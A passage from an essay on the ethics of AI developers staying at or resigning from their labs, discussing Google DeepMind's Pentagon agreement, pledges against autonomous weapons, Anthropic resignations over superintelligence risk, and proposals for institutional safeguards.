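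These are good reasons for Google to work with the armed forces, but weaker reasons to accept these terms. A company that declines a contract doesn't veto a military operation, because the government can buy elsewhere. Turner's proposal would have allowed many of the uses that a defender of the agreement would mention first. In practice, "lawful" means whatever the government's own lawyers accept, and outside experts have disputed some of their conclusions, such as that a second strike on shipwreck survivors was legal. Estlund's argument that soldiers may rely on a fair political process is hard to extend to Google, because the government was threatening a company that had refused its terms.

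Google's internal review sometimes stops a project. Bloomberg reported that Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of resources. But reviewers can only weigh the uses Google knows about, and Google may never learn how the Pentagon uses a model on a classified network.

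### A pledge is not a duty of the job

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner argues that people who signed the 2018 pledge had three honest options. They could explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, say they no longer held to it and why, or quit.

An employer can end a role obligation but not a personal pledge of this kind. Google wrote its AI principles and could rewrite them, which changed the job of the staff who enforced the old list. But Dean's promise was his own, so Google could not release him from it, and it would still have bound him at any other employer. Employees who never signed had made no such promise, even though DeepMind had signed as an organisation. They still had a general duty not to help anyone kill unjustly, and Liguori's objection seems to rest mainly on that duty.

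It is less clear that Google's agreement broke the pledge. A signatory could say that supplying a general-purpose model, under terms that discourage its use in autonomous weapons, doesn't count as supporting such weapons. Turner replies that Google has agreed not to control how a military that wants autonomous weapons uses its AI, and that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He has a point, since a person who can't find out whether they are keeping a promise has not taken much care to keep it. Signatories could also argue that the world has changed since 2018, but there are still no strong laws against these weapons, which is why they made the pledge.

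So signatories at least owed the public an explanation. Hassabis defended the change to Google's principles but does not appear to have reconciled the agreement with his own pledge. In August he handed over day-to-day management of Google DeepMind, saying he wanted to focus on the big picture, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

Dean did more in public than any other Google executive. He signed the brief and repeated his opposition to autonomous weapons and to AI surveillance of Americans. He too seems not to have said publicly how he could stay after Google signed. Fortune's *Sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind* (2026) reported in August that he was leaving after 27 years. He left to found a start-up with colleagues who, he said, wanted the fun and freedom of doing so. Turner wrote that Dean had now honoured his pledge, but acknowledged that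 no public information links his departure to the Pentagon. Dean did stop working for a company that sells AI to the Pentagon on these terms, but it is not known whether he would have left for that reason alone.

### Two people who share a fear

Jacob Coxon objected to the whole effort to build the most advanced AI, so refusing one task would not have addressed his concern. Coxon, who worked on the first stage of training models, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and left the industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought their safety work was real but inadequate, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

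He did not claim to have seen Anthropic break its rules. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, in four months there he had not seen it compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He worried that it would do so later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, but he stayed in his job. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

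Two well-informed people can agree that the danger is extreme and disagree about whether to stay. Their jobs may partly explain the disagreement, since Coxon's work made models more capable, while Hubinger's job is to make them safer. If Hubinger left, Anthropic might lose safety work that it needs whatever its competitors do.

### Does staying work?

People who stay can argue that they have influence, that their safety work does good, and that a worse person might replace them. Hassabis made the first argument to his biographer. After failing to negotiate a structure that would keep DeepMind's technology safe without anyone having to trust Google, he concluded that it was better to earn trust and be "at the table" when safety decisions came up. A current DeepMind employee gave the last argument some support, telling the BBC that people early in their careers could fill the posts of those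 who left over the company's direction.

People who leave can reply that staying makes them part of what they think is wrong. Their skills and reputation help the company, and each broken commitment makes the next one less credible. Turner argues that if people who pledged to oppose autonomous weapons stay at Google whatever it signs, the people they negotiate with will learn to ignore their objections. Leaving also attracts attention. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts. Few internal memos reach even a thousand, though a wide audience doesn't necessarily change policy.

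The Google case is evidence against the argument about influence. Hassabis had a seat at the table, but the agreement contained no binding concession on weapons or surveillance. Turner asks when such a seat would ever help if it could not help then. The case was unusually hard, though, because the government was pressing for the deal and had already punished a company that refused. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns suggests that staff who stay can sometimes stop a release.

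Turner also infers from the result that Dean never threatened to resign. That inference is fairly weak. Suppose there was initially a 50% chance that Dean had made a threat, and that the chance of stopping the deal or winning binding terms was 40% with a threat and 5% without one. Learning that the deal went ahead without binding terms then lowers the probability that Dean made a threat from 50% to about 39%.

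Better evidence of influence would be decisions that changed because staff objected, especially when the change cost the company money. A developer who stays for the sake of influence could write down in advance what it should achieve within a year, such as a delayed release or a right for the safety team to block one, and what would make them leave. If none of it has happened by then, inventing a new reason to stay would be a bad sign. Developers who do safety work could also ask whether the company uses their results when it decides what to release.

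How much a resignation influences a company also depends on who resigns. Turner thought Google would barely notice if 100 research engineers quit, but that losing Dean could badly damage its main AI project. He preferred one indispensable person to a group of ten because the company could offer large bonuses to a few of the ten, which would make the others doubt that the group would stay together. A credible threat to resign may achieve more than a resignation if the person is hard to replace, since the company can still reverse its decision. An ordinary engineer's better reason to leave is often to stop contributing, whatever the company does next.

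### How much can morality demand?

The ACM code does not mention resignation or how much a person should be willing to give up by resigning. Kant thought the clergyman in his example had to resign in some circumstances, but did not discuss how he would then support his family.

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people should prevent very bad things whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. By that standard, a researcher should give up a fortune for even a modest chance of averting a catastrophe. Samuel Scheffler argued a decade later that people may give extra weight to their own lives and projects. Shelly Kagan objected that if this extra weight lets someone keep $10,000 instead of saving a stranger, it also seems to let them harm a stranger to gain $10,000.

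Personal loss seems to be a much better excuse for failing to help than for doing harm. An engineer with a family may reasonably decide not to lose a job by campaigning against another team's release. The same engineer has a much weaker excuse for telling users that a dangerous model passed its tests, because that would mean deceiving people to protect an income.

The kind of loss a developer faces by leaving matters as well. Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. They may have been worth a lot, but he had never had that money, and he still owned shares in OpenAI. Turner said in his essay that he was unemployed and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Both men deserve credit, though developers who already have savings can usually afford such a choice. Someone who has spent years on a high salary has less excuse for staying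 than a graduate with debts.

A developer who quits may also lose the right to stay in the country. Many foreign engineers in the United States hold an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer. After the job ends, they generally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave. For some, leaving would mean taking children out of school or returning to a dangerous place. Quitting can also harm dependants who did not choose the sacrifice, such as a partner who needs medical insurance. These harms can justify staying in a job while refusing its worst tasks, and can excuse a person who stays when they should have left.

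Large rewards can also distort judgement. A researcher with $2 million of unvested shares may find the argument about influence more convincing than it is. They could ask whether it would still persuade them if the shares had vested yesterday. Employers and colleagues can make it easier to act well, for instance with legal funds or help finding another visa sponsor. Developers can also save some of a high salary in case they need to leave.

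### Developers or institutions?

In a 2025 essay in The New Atlantis, Dominic Burbidge argued that AI ethics should start with the people who write the code. Drawing on MacIntyre, he described programming as a practice with its own moral ends, which programmers must understand and pursue. Medical ethics likewise depends on doctors who care about their patients' health, and business ethics on accountants who keep honest records. If developers risk so much by acting on conscience, however, perhaps AI ethics should not depend on it.

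In *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics*, published in The New Atlantis, Brian Boyd replies to Burbidge that virtuous programmers are necessary but not sufficient, and that Burbidge did not explain who would employ them. Boyd argues that practices, in MacIntyre's sense, need well-ordered institutions, and he gives OpenAI as an example of what happens without them. In his account, OpenAI began as an earnest non-profit and, as it changed, pushed out many programmers who held to its original ideal. He wants companies that pursue profit only insofar as it comes from helping people flourish.

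Boyd's criticism fits the Google case well. Turner had the moral seriousness Burbidge asks for, and it did not change the contract. But founding better companies is a slow and uncertain remedy, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI both began with high ideals.

Turner concludes that ethically motivated people don't stand firm reliably enough for society to depend on them. He wants binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation. Hassabis doubts that such structures work inside a company. He told his biographer that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis, and that people who set firm limits years in advance will probably set the wrong ones. Turner answers that an executive involved in the decision faces the same crisis with less transparency, and with shares and friendships at stake.

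They may disagree less about outside institutions. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* describes Hassabis's proposal for a standards body within the US government to govern the companies that build the most advanced models. Such a body could help most when a company fears falling behind competitors if it acts alone. It would help less when the government is the customer demanding looser terms, as it was with Google.

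Institutions can also make it easier to do the right thing. If the law protected every employee who reported a grave danger, fewer people would have to risk their careers to give a warning. But someone would still have to notice the danger and report it, and the report would have to be read.

Turner's own proposal similarly depended on individuals. Google's chief scientist would have appointed a seven-member review body to advise on military contracts. Two seats would have gone to the cloud business, and the body could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. Google could have overruled it, but all AI staff would have learned of this from a yearly report. Turner designed the proposal with Dean in mind as chief scientist, but Dean left in August. His successor could have filled the body with people who never objected, though Google could not have dissolved it without advance notice.
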